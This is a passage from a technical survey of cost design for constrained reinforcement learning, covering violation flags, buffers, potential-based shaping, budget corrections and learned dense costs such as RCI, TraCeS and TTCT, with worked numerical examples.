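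Widening the flag helps here by revealing an unavoidable violation from more steps away, which is a different benefit from the one in a Lagrangian method. For example, a robot that moves 1 cm per step and is 75 steps from an unavoidable violation has a value of −0.06, so it looks feasible. Moving the threshold from 0.3 m to 0.45 m brings the flag 15 steps closer and raises the value to 0.09, so the robot no longer looks feasible. Xue and colleagues ask the language model for a cautious cost partly for this reason. They also predict future states with learned models, whose errors accumulate, so a shorter distance to the flag means fewer steps of error. As a further precaution, their version of the operator uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts.

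The signed margin doesn't always give an earlier warning than a −1/+1 flag. Suppose a robot slides towards a hazard at 1 cm per step, unable to brake or steer, and γ is 0.99. The margin's discounted value becomes positive about 50 steps before the robot crosses the limit if it will end up 0.20 m past it, but fewer than 20 steps before if it will end up only 2 cm past, because the large negative margins on the approach outweigh the small positive one at the end. The flag gives 68 steps of warning in both cases. At γ = 0.999, the margin's warning for the 2 cm violation lengthens to about 60 steps. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted update whose solution keeps the boundary between feasible and infeasible states in the right place.

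Reachability values are less useful once the robot has broken the rule. If it is already 0.20 m inside the limit, the worst margin from then on is at least 0.20 whatever it does, so leaving at once and staying put have the same value. The discounted operator also gives them equal values. This may partly explain the survey's warning that the value function alone doesn't guarantee a return to the feasible set. A summed flag or hinge does favour leaving early.

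The table shows how each type of solver handles each form of cost.

| Solver | Violation flag | Hinge cost | Cost with a buffer | Signed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Works if batches mix safe and unsafe steps; otherwise no gradient | Gives a direction inside hazards; no gradient if violations are rare | Gives a gradient before violations; permitted steps use budget | Fails: safe steps cancel violations |
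| Sauté RL | Good: a countdown of violating steps | Works with a budget in metres; shallow violations barely count | Permitted steps can exhaust the budget | Fails: safe steps refill the budget |
| Multiplier for each state (ALaM) | Good: an immediate violation exceeds the 0.1 tolerance | Poor in metres: 0.1 permits 1 mm of violation indefinitely | Penalizes permitted states near hazards | Fails: a state can pass despite a violation |
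| Reachability | Works as −1/+1, but misses violations over 68 steps away at γ = 0.99; as 0/1, safe states lie on the threshold | Poor: safe states lie on the threshold | A widened flag, recoded as −1/+1, warns earlier but rules out some safe states | Good, but warns late of shallow violations |

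## Distance penalties that change which policies count as safe

A buffer around hazards gives most solvers an earlier signal, but it also counts harmless behaviour against the budget, as it did for policy C. Reward designers have a standard technique for adding guidance without changing which policies are best. The technique also works for costs, but it is easier to get wrong there, and some mistakes make unsafe policies feasible.

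### Additions that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, uses a function Φ of the state, called a potential. At each step the program adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current state and s′ the next one. For a cost, Φ should be high near hazards, so that approaching them adds cost and retreating removes it. The proximity cost from earlier can serve as a potential, since it is 0 beyond 0.45 m and 1 at the 0.3 m limit. The additions total about 1 when the robot moves from 0.45 m to 0.3 m, and about −1 when it moves back.

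Over three steps, the discounted total of the additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out, the first of these terms vanishes in an endless task if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The second depends on where the robot starts, which the policy doesn't control. Every policy's cost return therefore shifts by the same amount:

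J_c′(π) = J_c(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

With a reward, nothing more needs doing, because subtracting the same number from every policy's return doesn't change their order. But a solver also compares the cost return with a budget, so the budget has to move too:

d′ = d − E[Φ(s₀)].

With this correction, J_c′ ≤ d′ exactly when J_c ≤ d, so the same policies are feasible. Achiam and colleagues derive the constant shift in the appendix to their CPO paper, although they don't use it to shape costs.

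Omitting the correction can greatly change which policies count as safe. Suppose the discounted budget is 2.5, the robot starts 1 m from the nearest hazard on average, and a language model writes Φ = 3 − distance because the lidar has a range of 3 m. The average starting potential is 2, so the budget should drop to 0.5. If it stays at 2.5, policies with a true cost return of up to 4.5 count as safe. If the model instead writes Φ = −distance, the budget should rise to 3.5, and leaving it at 2.5 limits the true cost return to 1.5. The two potentials differ only by a constant and give the agent the same guidance, but without the correction, the first allows three times the true cost return of the second.

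An engineer can estimate the correction by resetting the environment many times and averaging Φ over the starting states, but it is easier to choose a potential that is zero wherever the robot can start. The proximity potential is zero at every starting state if the robot always starts at least 0.45 m from every hazard.

The refunds also restrict which solvers can use the shaped cost. Belouadah and colleagues define step costs as non-negative in CSPO, and Sauté RL depends on a budget that never increases. A method with a tolerance for each state, such as ALaM, would need to shift the tolerance for state x by Φ(x). Reachability methods take a maximum instead of a sum, so the shaping terms don't cancel. The shaped cost therefore works mainly with solvers that limit an average total, such as CPO and ordinary Lagrangian methods.

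Jenner and colleagues also prove a converse: any addition with the same discounted total on every infinite trajectory from a given start state must be a shaping term with a bounded potential. Any other distance penalty that a language model writes therefore raises the cost of some trajectories relative to others. Changing the budget usually cannot then restore the original set of feasible policies.

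### Why the guidance fades

With potential-based shaping, the cost critic learns V_c(s) − Φ(s) instead of V_c(s), where V_c(s) is the expected future cost from state s and Φ(s) is the potential. Shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the expected future cost of taking a particular action in s, so the cost advantage, which is the difference between the two expected costs, stays the same. With an accurate critic, the shaped cost therefore leads to the same policy update as the plain flag.

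The potential Φ helps while the critic is still inaccurate. If Φ is already close to the true future cost, the critic has little left to learn. The ideal potential would be V_c itself, but V_c is unknown and the critic has to estimate it.

This limits what shaping can do about rare violations. If a batch contains no violations, an untrained critic that predicts zero everywhere will make approaching a hazard appear to increase cost, which discourages the agent from doing so. Once the critic has learned to predict −Φ(s), the advantages return to zero and the agent is no longer discouraged. A widened flag continues to discourage the agent because it changes the constraint. An engineer who wants the cost function to have this lasting effect, whether or not violations occur, has to accept a different set of feasible policies.

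### Two ways the cancellation fails

The first problem with the cancellation is that it leaves the term γ^T Φ(s_T) when an episode ends. With γ = 0.99, this term is negligible after 1,000 steps because the potential's weight is only 0.00004. In the 15-step apple task, with γ = 0.995, the weight is 0.93, so a policy that finishes near a hazard would have nearly the whole potential added to its cost, even if it never broke the rule.

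The remedy is to define Φ as zero once the episode has ended. The total cost is then right, but the costs of individual steps can be misleading. Suppose a collision ends the episode and the potential is 1 just outside the obstacle. Moving up to the obstacle adds about 1 to the total. The last step adds 1 for the collision and −1 for the drop in potential, so its cost is 0. A programmer who tests the function on a collision will see no cost and may try to correct this by leaving Φ at 1. An episode with a collision then costs about 2 in total, and one that ends harmlessly beside the obstacle costs about 1, the same as a collision under the binary flag alone.

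Shaping also needs care when a task has a fixed time limit. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that the original guarantee covers endless tasks and tasks with an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. Devlin and Kudenko later extended the guarantee to potentials that also depend on time, so a program can set Φ to zero at the last step.

Discounting causes the more dangerous failure. Some solvers train the critic on discounted costs but compare the budget with the undiscounted total for the episode. The undiscounted total of the shaping terms is

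γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})].

The last part lowers the cost for every step the robot spends near a hazard. If a robot stays at the 0.3 m limit, where Φ is 1, each step adds 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which subtracts 10 from the episode's cost over 1,000 steps. A robot that spends 35 steps a millimetre inside the limit and the other 965 at the limit has 35 violations but a shaped cost of about 25, so it meets a budget of 25. A robot that has 26 violations and spends the rest of the episode in open space exceeds that budget.

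Omitting γ and using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) makes the terms cancel in the undiscounted total but not in the critic's discounted total, where time near hazards then adds cost. No single shaping term makes them cancel in both totals if the totals use different discounts.

Keeping two costs is a cleaner repair. The critic trains on the shaped cost, with its own γ, and the solver compares the plain flag with the budget. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier update would use only the flag. The budget then needs no correction, and a badly chosen potential may slow training but can't change which policies count as feasible.

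### A distance cost with no refunds

AutoCost, by He and colleagues, reports a failure of this kind, although it doesn't describe the failure in terms of potentials. The signed cost was d(s_{t−1}) − d(s_t), where d is the distance to the nearest hazard or obstacle. This is a shaping term with Φ = −d and no discount, but it was used as the whole cost instead of being added to a flag. The negative values did so much damage because they cancel positive costs. Over an undiscounted episode, only the starting distance minus the final distance remains, so a budget of zero requires only that the robot finish at least as far from a hazard as it started. With discounting, the total is the starting distance minus a weighted average of all later distances, so time in open space can offset time inside a hazard.

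Their clipped version, max(d(s_{t−1}) − d(s_t), 0), adds cost for every approach and subtracts nothing for a retreat. If a robot moves from 1.0 m to 0.9 m and back fifty times, its clipped cost is 5.0, while its signed cost is 0. Another robot could drive from 1.0 m to 0.1 m, well inside the limit, and stay there for the rest of the episode at a total clipped cost of 0.9. Under any budget between 0.9 and 5.0, the robot parked in the hazard counts as safe and the harmless one does not.

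He and colleagues set the budget at zero, which excludes both. It also excludes almost every other policy, because the robot may never move closer to its nearest hazard, and it can hardly avoid doing so when crossing a floor with several hazards.

With this cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations but lost a lot of reward, while the Lagrangian version of PPO ended with almost no violations and what He and colleagues call satisfying reward. They show the results as training curves, without final numbers, and don't say in the text which Safety Gym task they used. The difference is still plausible because CPO's recovery steps ignore reward, while a Lagrangian method always keeps it in the objective.

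Another of their tests supports this explanation. They kept the original cost, which is never negative, and set the budget below zero, so no policy could meet it. With a budget of −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations, and with −1.0 it reached zero, again with a large loss of reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a budget of zero.

He and colleagues also tried a binary version of the distance cost, equal to 1 on any step where the distance doesn't increase. With this version, CPO eliminated violations and PPO-Lagrangian nearly did, but both lost most of their performance on the task. PPO-Lagrangian kept much more reward with the graded cost. The comparison between the flag and the graded cost is unusually close because both use the same distance readings and He and colleagues trained the same two algorithms on each.

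The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of grading. If the robot approaches at 1 cm per step, the flag's cost is 100 times the graded one. With a budget of zero, the penalty on an approach would then rise 100 to 10,000 times as fast under the flag as under the graded cost, depending on how the solver updates its multiplier. The flag also penalizes standing still, which the graded cost doesn't. A fair comparison would have divided the flag by about 100 and applied no penalty to stationary robots.

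### Searching for a cost automatically

None of the functions that He and colleagues wrote by hand gave both zero violations and good reward with both algorithms, so they used simulated evolution to search for one that did. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters. It read eight lidar values and returned an extra cost, which the program added to the environment's own cost.

The search began with 50 random candidates. For each, He and colleagues trained one agent with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian on a Goal task with hazards and the Point robot. They ranked the candidates by how much of the original cost their agents still incurred, and kept the best tenth. If more than a tenth had eliminated violations, they kept those whose agents earned the most reward. They then randomly changed the parameters of the candidates they kept to produce the next generation. No candidate in the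 first generation eliminated violations, but an increasing number did in later ones. The search took 54.1 hours on one workstation, compared with about four hours for an ordinary training run.

The winning function from the search, IC4SRL, assigned cost to positions next to a hazard as well as inside it, which in effect created a buffer. With the budget at zero, both algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, reached zero violations on the original task and on three others that differed in the obstacles or the job. Without the extra cost, neither did, though both earned more reward. With the wheeled Car robot, both again reached zero violations. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian did, and CPO failed to earn meaningful reward with or without the extra cost. Each test used five random seeds.

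The agents never met the constraint they were training on, because the sum of the original and extra costs stayed above zero even after the original cost had fallen to zero. The network's design probably made this unavoidable. He and colleagues used a sigmoid function to prevent negative costs, and if it produced the final output, that output was always above zero, so no policy could meet a budget of zero. The solver would log a failed run even if the robot never broke the rule.

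AutoCost found a useful function because it evaluated every candidate by the original cost. When He and colleagues trained agents on IC4SRL alone, the agents still committed some violations, but far fewer than agents trained on the original cost alone. IC4SRL worked best when added to the original cost, which is how the search had developed it.

### Closeness measured in steps

Some rules have no obvious measure of distance to a violation. A rule against dithering, for example, might forbid a robot from moving left, right, left, right, and closeness to that sequence can't be measured in metres. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) wrote such rules as finite automata, which move from one state to another as they read a sequence of symbols. After "left, right, left", the automaton is one symbol away from its violation state, and this count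 is a natural measure of how close the robot is to breaking the rule.

The plain version of their cost was positive only when the automaton reached a violation state. The dense version added a shaping term:

β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)),

where q and q′ are successive automaton states and β sets the strength. The potential was

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps to a violation / baseline).

The baseline is the episode length divided by the budget, so a 1,000-step episode with a budget of 25 has a baseline of 40 steps. The potential is 0.84 for a state from which the agent would typically break the rule in 10 steps, 0.5 for 40 steps, and 0.03 for 200 steps.

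Quint and colleagues estimated the expected number of steps from the agent's own experience and updated the estimate only between episodes. The terms still cancel within an episode, but the starting potential changes as the agent learns, so the budget correction would have to change too. They describe a fixed budget of 25 and mention no correction. The Safety Gym agents compare the budget with undiscounted episode costs. If Quint and colleagues' solver did the same, a β of 1, a γ of 0.99 and an average potential of 0.5 would have lowered the measured cost by about 5 per episode, a fifth of the budget.

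The dense cost helped only in some settings. On Safety Gym tasks, it gave more reward for the same amount of cost only when the penalty weight was small, in runs where reward and cost were both high. Quint and colleagues also trained agents with fixed penalties on three Atari games, covering eight combinations of game and rule. The settings chosen for fewest violations included the dense cost in three of the eight combinations, and the settings chosen for reward also included it in three. In one of the three cases chosen for fewest violations, the baseline agent had no violations either, so that case is little evidence that the dense cost helped.

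In Breakout, a rule required the paddle to stay close to the ball. The best agent with the dense cost broke it 6.15 times per 100 steps, compared with 13.40 for the baseline. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of making the cost dense, because the baseline agent had no penalty and couldn't observe the automaton's state.

Adding the automaton's state to the agent's observations helped more consistently. On the easier constrained Goal task with the Point robot, this reduced Lagrangian agents' violations from 92.5% to 42.7% of an unconstrained agent's, although their reward also fell from 91.8% to 75.0% of the unconstrained level. In six of twelve tasks, agents with the extra information were better on reward or cost and at least as good on the other. Giving the agent information about closeness as an observation can therefore help without changing the cost or the budget.

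In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) give each safety rule its own 0/1 flag and add a shaping term only to the reward, based on the goal and on comfort requirements such as keeping a pole nearly upright. This shaping leaves the costs unchanged, so the same policies remain feasible. A violation ends the episode, so each cost return is a discounted probability of failure, which makes the budget easy to explain. However, the shaped reward doesn't help train a cost critic when no violations have been recorded.

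### Shrinking the feasible set on purpose

Achiam and colleagues chose to change the feasible set in their experiments with CPO. Instead of the violation flag C, they constrained

C⁺ = C + Δ, with Δ ≥ 0.

The cost return of C⁺ is J_C + J_Δ, so a policy that meets the budget d has an expected violation cost of at most d − J_Δ. Since Δ is never negative, no policy that is over the budget under C can become feasible under C⁺.

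Δ was the chance of soon entering an unsafe state, as predicted by a small neural network retrained at every iteration. In one task, a simulated humanoid earned reward for running around a circle with a radius of 10, but the safe area was a strip extending only 2.5 to either side of the centre. The budget was 10 and the network predicted 20 steps ahead.

These numbers make the constraint much tighter than it looks. If the network correctly predicted with certainty that the robot was about to leave the strip, it would add 1 at each of the 20 steps before the exit. A one-step violation early in the episode would then add about 20 to the discounted cost, instead of 1, and exceed the whole budget. A robot that left the strip 20 separate times could incur this warning cost 20 times, while one that left once for 20 steps would incur it only once. The added term therefore penalizes repeated exits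 more than a single long one, whereas a plain flag treats them the same.

The weight on Δ has to suit the budget. In the four-legged robot's apple task, where the budget is 0.2, Achiam and colleagues multiplied the prediction, Δ, by 0.01. Twenty steps with a prediction of 1 then add 0.2, the entire budget. With a weight of 1, they would add 20, a hundred times the budget.

Δ also depends on the current policy. A spot beside the boundary has a high cost while the agent still often crosses it, and a lower cost once the agent has learned to turn away in time. This seems fairer than a fixed 0.45 m circle, but the set of feasible policies then changes during training. In the published experiments, adding Δ gave only a modest gain because CPO almost met the original constraint without it.

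### When extra caution is acceptable

Adding a non-negative cost to the violation flag, with the budget unchanged, can make safe policies infeasible but can't make unsafe ones feasible. A potential with the wrong budget, discount or value at termination can cause either error. The non-negative addition is therefore the better default for generated code that nobody has checked carefully. The flag has to stay in the sum, because unsafe policies can become feasible without it, as the clipped distance cost shows.

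The extra caution is worthwhile if violations are much worse than lost reward and the agent can do its job without the excluded behaviour. A delivery robot that can go around a hazard loses a few seconds, but a robot that has to hand somebody a cup, or dock with a charger beside a wall, may be unable to do its job. Comparing agents trained with and without the distance penalty will show how much reward is lost. More than one penalty shape is worth trying, since AutoCost's evolved function lost less reward than a wide hand-made margin.

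Extra caution is harder to justify when someone chose the budget deliberately. If a grid operator has agreed to tolerate a certain number of overloads, a buffer that a language model adds unasked overrides that agreement. Buffers also make it harder for researchers to compare algorithms, because agents trained with different buffers are solving different tasks. In either case, the final policy should be tested on the original flag and budget, whatever cost it was trained on.

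Later research has tried to keep the guidance that distance penalties give without permanently changing which policies count as safe. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) moves cost to earlier steps within an episode while keeping the episode's total the same. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* recounts related work on rewards. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a general method for turning an arbitrary bonus into a potential. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this method can change the best policy, and proposed an alternative that gradually reduces the bonus to zero by the end of training.

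The same schedule could work for a cost with a buffer. An engineer would start with the full buffer, while the agent is exploring and most needs the warning, then phase it out so that the last part of training uses only the violation flag. The multiplier would then need time to settle, because the value that suited the wider constraint may be wrong for the original one.

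## Learning a dense cost from binary verdicts

An engineer can get earlier warnings without writing a formula for how close the agent is to a violation. The 0/1 verdict can still define the rule, while a trained model estimates which earlier steps led to each violation and moves some of the cost onto them. If the new costs add up to the original total in every episode, the budget still limits the number of violations.

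### One violation spread over five steps

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* calls its version of this idea RCI. RCI works offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes. A monitor stops any episode that becomes unsafe at the first unsafe step. The agent's only safety information about each episode is where it stopped and a number, C, which is 1 if the monitor intervened and 0 if it didn't.

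RCI trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences, to predict C from the states and actions so far. Call its prediction after step t Ĉ_t, and set the prediction before the first step to zero. The cost of each step is the change in the prediction:

c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1}.

The last step also gets a correction, C − Ĉ_T, which makes up for any error in the final prediction.

Suppose a robot drives towards a hazard and crosses the 0.3 m limit on its fifth step. With made-up predictions, the costs are:

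| Step | Distance | Violation flag | Prediction | Redistributed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 m | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.42 m | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.35 m | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.28 m | 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1 | | 1.00 |

Step 5 receives a cost of 0.15 for the rise in the prediction, plus a correction of 0.05. Most of the total cost falls on steps 3 and 4, when the robot could perhaps still have turned away.

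If the robot does turn away after step 3, the prediction drops to 0.15 and then 0.02. The costs are 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, −0.25 and −0.15, which add up to zero. The costs of a safe episode must total zero, so negative costs must cancel any cost the robot incurs by approaching a hazard.

### Why equal totals preserve the constraint

The proof takes three steps. First, when the changes in the prediction are added up, everything cancels except the final prediction, and the correction replaces that with C:

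Σ c̃_t = Ĉ_T + (C − Ĉ_T) = C.

Second, since this holds for every episode, it also holds on average for any policy. The policies within budget are therefore the same under both costs, and so is the best one among them. Third, the Lagrangian contains the cost only through this average:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ r_t] − λ (E[Σ c̃_t] − d) = E[Σ r_t] − λ (E[C] − d).

It has the same value for every policy and every multiplier, so its solution is the same too.

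The argument holds even when the model's predictions are inaccurate, because they can put cost on the wrong steps but can't change the total. For example, a model that always predicts zero reproduces the original flag, with the whole cost on the last step.

Because the monitor stops each episode at the first violation, E[C] is the probability of a violation, and a budget of 0.05 allows a violation in one episode in 20. The proof also holds if C is the number of violating steps in an episode that runs to the end. A budget of 25 unsafe steps would then keep its usual meaning.

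The condition comes from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which studies tasks where the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. The paper proves that with a common way of training critics, the number of updates needed to correct the critic's errors can grow exponentially with the delay. It also proves that moving reward to other steps leaves the best policies unchanged if each episode's total stays the same. In the ideal redistribution, each step's reward equals the change that step causes in the expected total, so the expected future reward is always zero. A critic then only has to average immediate rewards.

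RCI's cost is equivalent to a flag plus undiscounted potential-based shaping, with the prediction as the potential. The potential is zero before the first step and after the last one, so the budget needs no correction.

### What breaks the equivalence

The proof uses undiscounted sums of costs, but RCI's constraint and the solver's update targets are both discounted. Under discounting, moving a cost to an earlier step increases its contribution to the total. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 contributes 0.13, and moving half of its cost to step 100 raises this to 0.25. A harmless episode in which the prediction rises by 0.5 at step 100 and falls back at step 200 contributes 0.12 instead of zero.

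If the predictions are never negative, these errors can only make the constraint stricter. Using γĈ_t − Ĉ_{t−1} for every step before the last and C − Ĉ_{T−1} for the last step makes the discounted totals match exactly.

Without the correction, an imperfect fit would change the episode's total, so a violating episode whose prediction ends at 0.6 would total 0.6 instead of 1. A bad fit can also leave the total intact but make the method pointless. RCI's training loss, as written, compares the prediction with C only at the end of an episode, where the unsafe step is visible. A network could therefore predict nearly zero until that step, which would reproduce the sparse flag. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that a model used in this way must be trained to predict the total at every step.

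The costs also depend on history. Two robots in the same place can have different costs if one has been approaching the hazard and the other leaving it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that an ideal redistribution generally depends on history in this way, so the standard equation for training critics no longer holds. A critic given only the current state has to average over the histories that led to it.

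Like shaped costs, redistributed costs suit only solvers that limit an average episode total. In the safe episode above, the running total reaches 0.40 after step 3, so Sauté RL would treat a budget of 0.1 as exhausted. A reachability method would use the highest single cost, which is 0.40 in the violating episode and 0.30 in the safe one, whereas the flag gives 1 and 0.

A method with a tolerance for each state, such as ALaM, has an odder problem, because better predictions leave less future cost for it to detect. After step 4 of the violating episode, a cost of 1 is still to come under the binary flag, but only 0.20 under the redistributed cost. If the model had predicted the violation with 95% confidence by then, only 0.05 would remain, and the state would fall within ALaM's tolerance of 0.1 one step before a certain violation.

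### Results on driving and reaching

RCI was tested on a simulated highway, where a car must stay more than 0.2 units from other vehicles, and on a robot arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. Policies trained to ignore safety generated 5,000 episodes for each task, and every agent was trained with the same offline Lagrangian method. One baseline ignored cost, another used the sparse flag, and a third, called Hazard, used a classifier that scored each step by whether it resembled steps from unsafe episodes and whether it looked like a stopping point.

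RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks and had fewer than either the sparse flag or Hazard. The comparison with Hazard is more interesting because Hazard also assigns cost to early steps but doesn't make the costs add up to the verdict. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that constraint, since Hazard also scores each step without its history.

On the highway, RCI's reward did not differ significantly from that of the agent that ignored safety (p = 0.35), but with about five runs on each side, such a test would detect only a large loss. Under the tightest budget shown, the car kept well away from traffic but also left the highway entirely. It made progress under a looser budget.

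Redistribution changed what the cost critics learned to predict. With the sparse flag, the predicted cost was near zero almost everywhere except at the unsafe position, even when the car was already dangerously close to another vehicle. With RCI, the predicted cost rose gradually along the approach, so the model had in effect learned a proximity cost from stop signals alone.

The developers also corrupted the labels, moving the stopping point by up to 15 steps in one test and flipping the verdict on 20% of episodes in another. Violations rose less with RCI than with the sparse flag or Hazard.

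The experiments use budgets from the 10th to the 50th percentile of the recorded episodes' costs, but if every episode costs 0 or 1, those percentiles can only be 0 or 1. The budgets presumably come from a different total, such as a discounted one, in which case the equal-totals proof doesn't apply to them exactly. The experiments also don't include a hand-written graded cost, so they can't show whether a learned one works better.

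### Labels without a known cost or threshold

RCI assumes that someone can identify the first unsafe step and choose a budget. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) requires only that a person or monitor accept or reject an episode, or the first part of one. The agent has no access to what the labeller is measuring or to the limit on it. Leaving the lane to avoid a pothole, for example, may be acceptable at low speed but not at high speed, and a labeller can judge this more easily after watching than write a formula for it beforehand.

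TraCeS trains a network to estimate the probability P_t that no violation has occurred by step t. The network can only lower this estimate as the episode continues, since a later action can't undo a violation. Each step's cost is

c̃_t = −log(P_t / P_{t−1}),

which is zero if the estimate doesn't change and large if it falls sharply. If P_t for the five-step violation runs 0.99, 0.98, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.05, the costs are 0.01, 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 2.64. They total 3.0, the negative logarithm of 0.05, so TraCeS doesn't preserve the flag's total.

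The method derives its own budget from the share of episodes the user says should be acceptable. In the main experiments this share is 90%, so the budget on the summed cost is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. By Jensen's inequality, any policy within this budget has an average predicted acceptance of at least 90%. However, a policy can meet the 90% target and still exceed the budget. If 95% of its episodes have a predicted acceptance of 1 and the other 5% have 0.01, the average is 95%, but the cost return is 0.23, more than twice the budget. The guarantee covers only the network's predictions, which can be wrong.

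TraCeS estimates whether a violation has already happened, while RCI predicts whether one will happen, which affects how early each can warn. A perfect TraCeS estimator would keep P_t at 1 until the violation and drop it at that step, so its cost would be a binary flag again. In practice, the learned cost tended to peak near the violation and spread partly over neighbouring steps. The costs are never negative, so they don't have the refund problem.

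Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with speed limits or boundaries. The true cost was a flag and the true threshold was 25 violating steps per episode, but TraCeS saw only the accept or reject labels. They compared it with solvers given both the true cost and the threshold:

| Method | Tasks with average cost under 25 |
|---|---|
| TraCeS | 12 of 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | 7 of 12 |
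| PID Lagrangian, true cost | 11 of 12 |

TraCeS did better without the true cost than PPO-Lagrangian did with it, even though it uses PPO-Lagrangian as its solver, but the two methods have different targets. PPO-Lagrangian targets an average cost of exactly 25, so chance alone will often leave it slightly above. TraCeS is meant to keep 90% of episodes under 25, which usually requires a lower average. It also earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 11 of the 12 tasks, such as Ant, where it earned 2,885 compared with 3,313. The results show that verdicts can replace a cost function at a moderate loss of reward, but not that a learned cost is better than a true one.

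The verdicts were also less sparse than "accept or reject" suggests. In the main experiments, TraCeS received a label every 5 or 20 steps, so a 1,000-step episode had about 50 of them. It used roughly 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes per task, after pretraining on others. When limited to 1,000 labelled episodes, it kept the average under 25 on all 12 tasks. With one label at the end of each episode and 5,000 episodes, it kept the average under 25 on two of four tasks, and on the HalfCheetah task the average rose to 50.8.

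A simpler baseline learned a cost and a threshold together, and with 1,000 labelled episodes it stayed under a cost of 25 on only two tasks. One likely reason is that many pairs of cost and threshold fit the labels equally well, since adding the same amount to every episode's total cost and to the threshold leaves every verdict unchanged. TraCeS avoids this ambiguity by expressing its cost as a probability.

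Low and colleagues ran one small study with a human labeller, who judged whether HalfCheetah fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled episodes per run, 20 of 30 test episodes were acceptable with TraCeS, compared with 15 and 10 for two other methods. The result is encouraging, but there were too few episodes to draw a strong conclusion.

### Learning from descriptions of episodes

The rule can also supply the training signal. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies rules about whole episodes, such as "after you touch lava, don't step on grass". Code that flags violations of this rule has to track whether the agent has already touched lava, and the decisive mistake may come long before the flag.

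Dong and colleagues' method, TTCT, learns from recorded episodes, each paired with a sentence describing a rule it broke. It trains one network to encode episodes and another to encode text, so that an episode's encoding is close to that of a rule it breaks. During policy training, the cost is 1 once the similarity between the episode and the rule passes a threshold. On test data the method caught 98% of violations, and 81% of its alarms were correct. It still depends on hand-written code, because the sentences came from a program that analysed the episodes using templates.

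On all other steps, a second component assigns a cost between 0 and 1. During training, the costs of the steps before a violation must add up to a total that another small network predicts from the text. Both the step costs and the total are learned, and nothing ties the total to the true verdict. The step costs are also always positive, so they accumulate even in a safe episode. An average of 0.005 per step adds 1 over 200 steps, the same as a violation. TTCT therefore makes the constraint stricter than the rule, by an amount nobody chooses.

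Dong and colleagues trained three solvers on TTCT's cost and on the standard ground-truth cost. Every violation ended the episode, so the average true cost is the share of episodes with a violation:

| Task | Solver | Ground-truth cost | TTCT | TTCT without step costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Grid world | PID Lagrangian | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Grid world | FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
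| Robot navigation | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Robot navigation | PID Lagrangian | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Robot navigation | FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

TTCT had fewer violations than the ground-truth cost in all six comparisons, and its reward was about the same or higher. In five of the six, removing the step costs increased violations. The exception was FOCOPS in the grid world, where removing them halved the reward. The step costs clearly help, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do so by giving better guidance or by making the constraint stricter. A good control would have been to lower the budget for the agents with the ground-truth cost until both groups had equal reward. Even the best agents broke the rule in about one episode in ten, which is far too often for dangerous tasks.

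### A generated flag as the source of verdicts

A flag written by a language model could replace the monitor in RCI. The program runs on every step of every recorded episode and its outputs give the episode's total. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, labels its data in a similar way. A detector checks for a forbidden event after each action, and one hit makes the whole episode unsafe. For a budget in violating steps, the flags should be added up instead:

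```python
def redistribute(flags, predictions):
    total = sum(flags)            # from the generated function
    costs, previous = [], 0.0
    for p in predictions[:-1]:    # from the sequence model
        costs.append(p - previous)
        previous = p
    costs.append(total - previous)
    return costs
```

The last line includes the correction, so the costs always add up to the number of flagged steps. The language model only has to translate the rule and doesn't have to choose a buffer, a slope or a unit. The sequence model is much harder to inspect than the generated function, but it can't change an episode's total cost.

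No published study appears to have tried this. Xue and colleagues start from a generated 0/1 cost, but they obtain graded values with a reachability method instead of redistributing the cost. The nearest relative concerns rewards. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Reward*, had GPT-4o write code that turns each state and action into a few meaningful numbers, such as measures of progress or efficiency. The model wrote several versions, combined them into an improved one and corrected it until it ran on sample data. A small network then learned to convert those numbers into step rewards φ whose sum matched the episode's reward R, by minimising

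E[(R − Σ φ_t)²].

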